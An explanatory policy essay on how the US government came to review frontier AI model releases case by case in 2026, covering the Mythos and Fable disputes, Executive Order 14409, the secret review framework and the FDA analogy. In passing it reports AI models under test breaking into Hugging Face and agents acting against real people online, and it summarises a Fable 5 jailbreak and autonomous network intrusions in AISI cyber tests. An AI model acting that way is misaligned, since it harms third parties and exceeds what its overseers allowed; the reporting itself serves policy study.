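# Licensing frontier AI one model at a time, and the case for independent audits of the developers

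## How the United States came to decide on AI releases one model at a time

In 2026 the United States government began to influence when American companies could release their most powerful AI models and which customers could use them first. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and President Donald Trump's administration has not published the criteria it uses. The administration calls the process voluntary, but critics from several political camps call it de facto licensing because they believe developers cannot safely decline. Some of these critics want independent bodies to audit the companies instead.

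A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It stops being a frontier model once better ones appear. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers, or labs. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the think tank Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

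A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer writes the framework and can change it. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A standard is a shared, written requirement set by someone other than the company, so that an outsider can check the company's conduct against it. An audit is a check of this kind, in which an outside body compares stated claims with evidence and reports a conclusion.

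Licensing requires a company to get government permission before it may operate or release a product, as drug regulators require for new medicines. A licensing official for AI would examine one model, usually near the end of its development, and decide whether the developer may release it and to whom. An auditor would report on the developer's practices as a whole, including how it tests its models, guards them against theft and uses them internally, even those that no customer has seen. The two judgements can differ because a careless company may produce a harmless model, and a careful one may produce a model that nobody should release widely yet.

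In the United States, decisions about single models came first, and they came before anyone had settled on a design for making them.

### The refusal over Mythos Preview

Trump began his second term by removing most of the existing federal oversight of frontier models. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which effectively ended safety-testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. One testing body survived, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept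 testing the models of companies that agreed.

US policy changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, flaws that an intruder can use to break into a system. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) recounts that some were in every major operating system and web browser, and that some had gone unnoticed for decades. Because attackers could also use the model to find such flaws, Anthropic kept it from the public, briefed the government, and gave access to a small group of companies through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could patch their software first. The group included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*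 (2026).

Later that month Anthropic proposed to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 29 April, and The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relayed it abroad. Officials were reportedly worried about security and feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing capacity to serve the model to government customers as well.

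The evidence for the refusal is good but indirect. Bloomberg's confirmation came from an anonymous administration official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, and Anthropic at first declined to comment. It later disputed only one of the reasons for the refusal. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson told Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that Anthropic was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". By discussing with officials which customers to admit, Anthropic has in practice given them a say in the decision.

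It is less clear what gave the White House that say. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the newsletter writer Zvi doubted that the White House had any legal role in the decision, but noted that Anthropic honoured its refusal anyway. He thought it would have been unwise to find out what would happen if Anthropic didn't. He also reported that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give important European firms access to the model, and that Anthropic wanted to agree. If he was right, the White House was also deciding which foreign companies could use the model to find security holes in their own systems.

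Relations between the government and Anthropic were bad at the time, which affects how people have since interpreted what officials did. Talks about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings had broken down early in the year. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court. By late April the White House had begun to mend the relationship, partly because federal agencies wanted to use Mythos Preview.

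Meanwhile, the older, milder arrangement expanded on 5 May, when Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the similar agreements they had had since 2024. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These tests informed the government but had no formal consequences for a release. Zvi immediately asked whether a model could now fail one, and whether officials would then tell the developer to hold it back. A day earlier, reports had appeared that the administration was considering an executive order to make review before release mandatory.

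### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was softer than those reports had suggested. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot create powers over private companies that the law does not already provide. Much of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 3 describes the release process.

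Trump gave the task to three officials: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre had done the 40 assessments, had only a consulting role, through NIST.

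Under section 3(a), these officials must build a classified set of benchmark tests to measure how capable an AI model is in offensive and defensive cyber work. They must also decide on a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers receive the assessments "as appropriate". Only cyber capability counts toward the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The order does not define "covered frontier model", so a developer cannot tell from any public text whether its next model will count. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists that missing definition first among the details left open.

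Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework, which the agencies are to design with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered one. It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It could also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and banking. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* points out that an unsigned draft had set 90 days, so the 30-day limit was a concession.

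In the order's text, those 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though press summaries often describe them as a window before public release. The order thus implies that the government sees the model first, then selected partners, then everyone else. It sets a time limit only for the government's stage, and does not say how long a model may stay with the trusted partners or who decides when that stage is over. It also does not say what happens if the government's testers find something alarming, and it provides no power to block a release and no way to appeal.

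The disclaimer in section 3(c) provides that section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that developers would have to meet before they build, publish or distribute a new AI model. It does not guarantee that developers will never need permission, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. Section 5 also contains the customary clause that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer who believed that officials were running a licensing scheme could not sue on the disclaimer alone.

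The Congressional Research Service interpreted the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stopped short of formal licensing. In early July it warned that the order might prove too weak, because a major developer could decline to take part or officials could define covered models too narrowly. It also noted a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry so that their own staff have broad access to the most advanced frontier models, which would make the government a customer for the models it examines.

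### The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the administration used a much stronger tool: export controls, which are legal restrictions on passing sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. American rules can apply them even to foreigners inside the country. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

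Mythos 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, the subject of the dispute in April, but many accounts call both "Mythos", which can lead readers to think mistakenly that the government had recalled the April preview. Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that access to all its other models would continue. Fable 5 was a commercial product, not a restricted preview, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

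Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and announced this the same day. It said it did this to comply and described no grace period. The company did not explain why a ban on foreigners required a complete shutdown, but the likely reason is that an online service that has never had to check its customers' nationality cannot start doing so in an evening.

Most of what the public knows about the letter comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the story sounded, but other sources support the fact of the order. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and the Congressional Research Service later referred to the suspension as an action of the administration. The reasons for the order are less certain. Anthropic wrote that the letter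 contained no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was non-universal, meaning that it worked only in particular circumstances and yielded limited results. A universal jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards very broadly and opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. The company had watched a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It added that the US government itself had joined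 Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers in thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

If that account is accurate, the government recalled a product over a weakness that every competing product shares. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases. Officials may have known more than they told the company, but the public cannot check because the government's evidence is not available. Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this action did not meet that description.

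The administration lifted the access restrictions in late June. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that this followed weeks of discussion, during which Anthropic built additional cybersecurity safeguards. This looks much like a licence with conditions, since the company changed its product and the government then restored permission. However, that description rests on press reporting rather than a published decision showing which safeguard satisfied which concern.

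The June action did not contradict the text of the disclaimer in the executive order, although the Center for American Progress calls it a "stark contradiction", because the Commerce Department acted under export-control powers that the order had left untouched. But other developers now knew that the disclaimer gave them limited protection. If they turned down a request under the voluntary framework, the government could use those powers without notice to take a flagship product off the market within hours.

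### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company with a major model ready. On 25 June, when the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force or just ending, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. The request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. Axios cited one unnamed source and described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The earlier objection over Mythos Preview concerned a programme that was already running.

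OpenAI confirmed the core of the report a day later. It wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

The accounts differ on who picked the customers. OpenAI described its partners as ones "whose participation has been shared with the government", which would fit a company that drew up its own list and sent officials a copy. Axios' source said the government had approved the partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The remark is second-hand,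 but it is specific and comes from the person best placed to know. The executive order describes developers and the government working together to select trusted partners, which would cover either arrangement, but the framework that was to contain the procedure did not yet exist in June.

On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that this formalised government approval for public releases. "Formalised" is a strong word for an approval known from a news report, with no decision or criteria available to outsiders. The twelve days fell in the stage between release to trusted partners and general release. The order sets no time limit for that stage and no rule about who ends it, but in practice OpenAI waited for the government.

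Altman was conciliatory afterwards, saying that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, though he did not detail them. He told Fortune that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next round to go more smoothly now that his company knew how it worked. That expectation shows one way an unwritten procedure can favour companies that have been through it before.

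The administration has maintained throughout that it does not license AI models. The disclaimer in section 3(c) states this position formally, and officials have since continued to describe companies' actions as voluntary. In August, when OpenAI slowed down its next model, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. The public record of the GPT-5.6 release contains no order to OpenAI from an official, only a request made within two weeks of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI complied at a commercial cost.

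### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The executive order produced two more initiatives that summer, a framework for model releases and a cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which are sometimes mentioned together. Gold Eagle is a central office that collects reports of software vulnerabilities, checks them, and coordinates who repairs what and in which order. Section 2 of the order had called for a clearinghouse within 30 days, by 2 July, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised that his department would use frontier AI to stay ahead of adversaries and protect the financial system. The law firm K&L Gates stresses in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the release framework was a separate matter with its own timeline.

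Gold Eagle still depends on the framework, because it needs frontier models to find vulnerabilities and the government gets early access to such models through the framework, as American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* explains. Officials therefore have a practical reason to want a powerful model weeks before anyone else, in addition to wanting to see whether it is dangerous. The announcement of the clearinghouse named no company partners and gave no indication of how a bank might join.

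The framework was due on 1 August. A few days before, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unsettled how the review would run, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was truly voluntary. Developers hoped that a final text would clear up weeks of uncertainty. On 3 August the White House said that the framework was finished, but that it would not disclose its contents. It also would not say who had seen the document or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The test metrics also stayed secret, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

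Some of this secrecy follows from the order, which requires classification only for the benchmarking process in section 3(a). That is understandable, since a published test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for and attackers what the government fears. But the White House also chose to withhold the framework in section 3(b), which the order does not require to be classified. The framework was to cover ordinary administrative matters, such as how a developer asks for a determination and how partners are chosen.

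The administration came under pressure to publish the framework. A group of senators wrote to ask for information, and by 9 September a coalition of organisations from left and right had asked for the text. By then the White House had told Axios that it did not plan to release the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview of the framework had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run. The details matter a great deal to these developers because, even if they release a model to trusted partners first, they cannot keep any control over it once it is public.

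### From GPT-6 Astra to December

The first known test of the finished framework was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it shows how hard it has become to tell a company's caution from the government's. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the model's release because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, including a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although Astra was not involved. OpenAI later placed Astra at the "critical" cyber level of its own safety framework, the first of its models to be rated at that level.

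OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with some cybersecurity customers. Other paying customers were to follow, but users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. This sequence resembles the one in the executive order, which also puts defenders ahead of the public. Altman confirmed to Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it."

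According to OpenAI's chief executive, the government did review Astra, but it is unclear whether the review changed anything. OpenAI had said openly that the limits on GPT-5.6 were the government's idea. It attributed Astra's staged release to its own safeguards, and neither side has described a change that officials requested. The review may have found nothing to object to. OpenAI may also have designed the launch, after June, so that nobody in Washington would object, in which case the government would have had considerable influence without any visible sign of it.

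Even less is public about other developers. It is unclear whether officials reviewed Google's Gemini 4 Argon before its launch, or what they concluded if they did. Nor have releases slowed. By 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released models named Hydrogen and Neon. *AI #195*, one of Zvi's weekly round-ups, covered them all. A process that handles each model separately has to keep up with this pace, and outsiders cannot tell which of these models it covers.

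The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, published *The Many Open Questions*. The article listed what nobody outside the process could answer: which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Sharing with foreign governments had been an issue since the spring, when European access to Mythos Preview was in dispute.

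By then the administration had started a second effort. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes standards for advanced models, the possible costs of too much regulation, and whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches. Clayton has been blunter than the August officials were. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that he told an interviewer Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He favours a timely, comprehensive system for reporting incidents.

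On 3 December, members of the force met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September on internal controls and outside auditors. They agreed on dates for carrying it out, the first of which is 31 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these dates but reports nothing new about the release framework. Executive Order 14409 therefore remains the only public text on how the government reviews a model before release, and it predates any reviews done under it.

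## The case for government decisions on each powerful model

No official has published a full argument for deciding on AI releases one model at a time. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, came closest on 6 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which new models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States.

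The order that Trump signed four weeks later contained no such requirement. David Sacks, the chief White House adviser on AI, had secured its voluntary wording, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). He associated licensing with "regulatory capture", in which the largest companies control the body that oversees them. Ten days later the administration used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anyway. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Because a company can turn down a request, anyone who thinks a model is dangerous has a practical reason to want the government to have the power to refuse its release.

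Four claims support having the government decide on each powerful model. Dangerous capabilities can appear faster than anyone can write rules for them. A release is hard to undo. Only the state knows certain things about foreign threats and exposed infrastructure. Companies produce better evidence when someone can refuse them approval.

### Capability that outruns the rules

The best evidence for urgency comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Its test called The Last Ones requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed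 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and little defensive software, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The success rate is also uncertain because the model made only ten attempts. Its three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, at 95% confidence.

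AISI's follow-up in May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement alone could be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI did not claim a new, faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks last eight hours or more.

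An independent analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), supports part of this account. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose steeply in April and May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

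On 1 December AISI reported tests on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own.

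These results make it hard to write a fixed threshold into law. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which test skills in isolation. A legislator who used those challenges to define a dangerous model would have set a threshold that no model met. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the challenges.

But government tests go out of date quickly too. The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design and build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Officials who decide case by case still need a measure of danger, and theirs may last no longer than one written into law. The speed of progress is therefore a better reason to let an agency revise its tests without a new law each time than to have no law. In *Licensing Frontier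 AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, supported a licensing statute and wrote that speed might be the regulator's most important attribute.

### How far a release can be undone

The June action showed that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers. What users have already done with the model is harder to reverse. An intruder who used it to copy a company's data keeps the data, and a rival who has collected enough of its answers can train a cheaper imitation on them, a method called distillation. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* listed distillation among the risks if China had access to Mythos.

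The argument is strongest for open-weight models because users can download them and strip out the safeguards, and no authority can recall the copies. But the documented interventions of 2026 all concerned models that American companies ran on their own servers, where a mistake is easiest to correct.

A hold can also give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. In June an administration official told Axios that Anthropic's models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. How much time a hold gives defenders depends on how soon someone else offers a similar model. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Delaying one American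 model can therefore give defenders some months at most, and less if a competitor is already selling something similar.

In April a competitor seemed to be offering similar capabilities to the public. The day after the White House's refusal over Mythos Preview became public, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. Epoch AI later explained that the models had looked similar partly because some early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview. The version that Project Glasswing's members received was clearly better at exploiting flaws. The White House may have had a sound reason to treat the two models differently, but it never cited this difference.

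A delay also doesn't help defenders if they lose the model too. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences when the June suspension cut them off. Security chiefs had warned that the window to prepare was closing, and in her view the restriction "narrows that window further", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported. The executive order's staged release avoids this problem because chosen defenders get the model before the public does.

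### What only the government knows

A developer can measure how well its model attacks a test network, but it usually cannot know which foreign intelligence services are trying to obtain the model or which weaknesses they have already found in American power grids and banks. The classified tests and the NSA's role in the executive order reflect this limit.

Officials can gain some of this knowledge only once they have the model. In April the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system, wanted to use Mythos to find out where companies and local governments were vulnerable, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This is a good reason to give the government early access, but it does not by itself justify a veto, because an agency that learns of a weakness can warn the system's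 owner whether or not the model is released.

The June action is the best test of the argument, but accounts of it conflict. The official who spoke to Axios said that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was Amazon. If the jailbreak claim was the whole reason, officials relied on a private company's finding that Anthropic could have examined as well as they could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three phone calls that the method did not really free the model from its safeguards. Semafor, however, linked the limits to concerns about Chinese access, a matter on which the government might know more than the developer. Semafor could not establish how the White House had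 learned of the problem or which organisation had used the model.

Because the evidence is secret, no one can publicly prove or disprove the officials' argument. A judge or a congressional committee with security clearance could examine the evidence without publishing it, but the executive order does not provide for such a review.

### What drug approval requires at each stage

Scholars have also explored Hassett's comparison with the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe the FDA's method as "approval regulation", in which the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step. Because the regulator can refuse, the company has a reason to run the tests properly.

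A drug company first tests a molecule on animals. It then needs investigational new drug status before it may study the drug in people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a very large file of results, which the regulator uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the regulator can demand more trials, collect reports of harm, change the label or take the drug off the market.

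The incentive to keep testing arises because the regulator requires more proof than the company would. A company willing to launch a product when it is 80% confident in it has to keep testing if the regulator wants 95%. It also wants the regulator to trust it because it has more products coming. Frontier developers resemble drug companies in this respect, since each will want to release another model within months. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the official decision.

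Carpenter and Ezell also expected the frontier AI industry to suit approval regulation in some ways. Training is so expensive that only a few companies may be able to afford it. These companies also need huge data centres, whose operators could report large training runs to a regulator.

Other parts of the comparison fit poorly. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. In the spring, AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same name but different abilities. A drug that fails its trials is also harmless on the shelf, whereas thieves can steal an unreleased model. Testing can do harm too. In a separate AISI evaluation, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. A decision at release comes too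 late to prevent harm from earlier theft or testing.

The hardest problem is measuring a model's risks. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they have large trials and established statistics for estimating how likely it is. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms a frontier model might cause, or estimates of how likely they are. Testers tend to look for the failures they can imagine, as financial regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle, along with the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests.

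Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. The law added review before sale in the 1930s and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI regulators could learn in the same gradual way, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst risks might leave no chance to learn from a mistake. Supporters of early control would begin their argument with that concession.

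Opponents argue that people die while a regulator deliberates. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to such drugs. For AI, the harms of delay would include software flaws that the delayed model could have helped to fix.

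### Discretion, or a licence set out in law

Present American practice includes a veto of sorts, but it does not tell developers what evidence they must produce, as approval regulation would. A drug company knows which trials it must run, whereas a frontier developer does not know which tests the government uses or what score would lead officials to object. The developer therefore has less reason to produce any particular evidence than to stay on good terms with the officials. Developers also produce some evidence without a formal veto. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the release, describes how the company used automated benchmarks and expert assessments to test the model against the "critical" threshold in its framework. But OpenAI wrote that threshold itself, and it did this work after the June action, when it had good reason to expect official scrutiny.

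Smith's proposal shows what a statutory regime could look like. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre in which OpenAI trains a model, and OpenAI would need one licence to train the model and another to release it. Conditions would include protection against theft, tests during and after training, and monitoring once customers have access. The regime would cover dangers that arise before release, which the current process covers only if a developer volunteers an unfinished model. Smith also warned that vague requirements would leave gaps and that excessive ones could keep a few companies dominant.

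People who support such a law can therefore oppose what the administration is doing. Zvi thinks prior restraint, which requires developers to get permission before release, is or soon will be necessary for the leading labs' largest models. He wants formal procedures that are hard to abuse, and he expects an improvised system to reward well-connected companies and invite corruption. Sacks took nearly the opposite position. He had kept licensing out of the executive order, but he defended the June action, saying Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

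Defenders of the current practice need to show that refusals achieve something that testing and advice do not. The June case comes closest to showing this. Anthropic declined to pause, the government stopped it, and Anthropic then added safeguards. If those safeguards block attacks that the old ones let through, the government's power to refuse made the difference, but nobody has published such a comparison. Defenders would also have to show that officials treat equally capable models alike, and that banks, utilities and agencies repair their systems during a delay. A statute with a published threshold could settle the question of equal treatment, but its supporters would first have to find a measure of danger that stays useful for longer than the law takes to pass.

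## What the critics say is missing

The United States has no published standard for what a developer must show before releasing a frontier model. Dean Ball made this complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June, when only selected customers could use GPT-5.6. Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI. He thought even the administration did not know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. He predicted that officials would say "no" to every request for a general release until the administration had a standard.

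That prediction proved wrong within weeks. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, more than three weeks before the framework was due. But officials explained their approvals no better than their refusals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that no one knew what had made the Anthropic and OpenAI models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A rival preparing its own launch could tell from the two cases that approval was possible, but not what it required.

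Officials have reasons for keeping some of this vague. A hacking test has to stay secret to be useful, and Ball expected any standard written in June to be irrelevant by September. The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump on 9 September, among them the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Public Citizen, accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. Their letter, published as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked for the rest of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. This is a reasonable division. Exam boards publish a syllabus and keep the questions secret, and an agency could tell developers which dangers it tests for and which documents to provide.

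The signatories also argued that Congress needs the text while it works on its own AI rules, and that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Access is unequal, but the letter names no developer that lost business because of it, so the harm to competition is still a prediction.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the government's testers have not finished within their 30 days, or if they and the developer still disagree about a flaw. The developer can formally go ahead, but the Brennan Center notes that developers know they could face legal and financial backlash if they do. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* raises a more remote possibility, that the government and a developer could keep a model among "trusted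 partners" indefinitely. So far this has not happened to any model known to have gone through the process.

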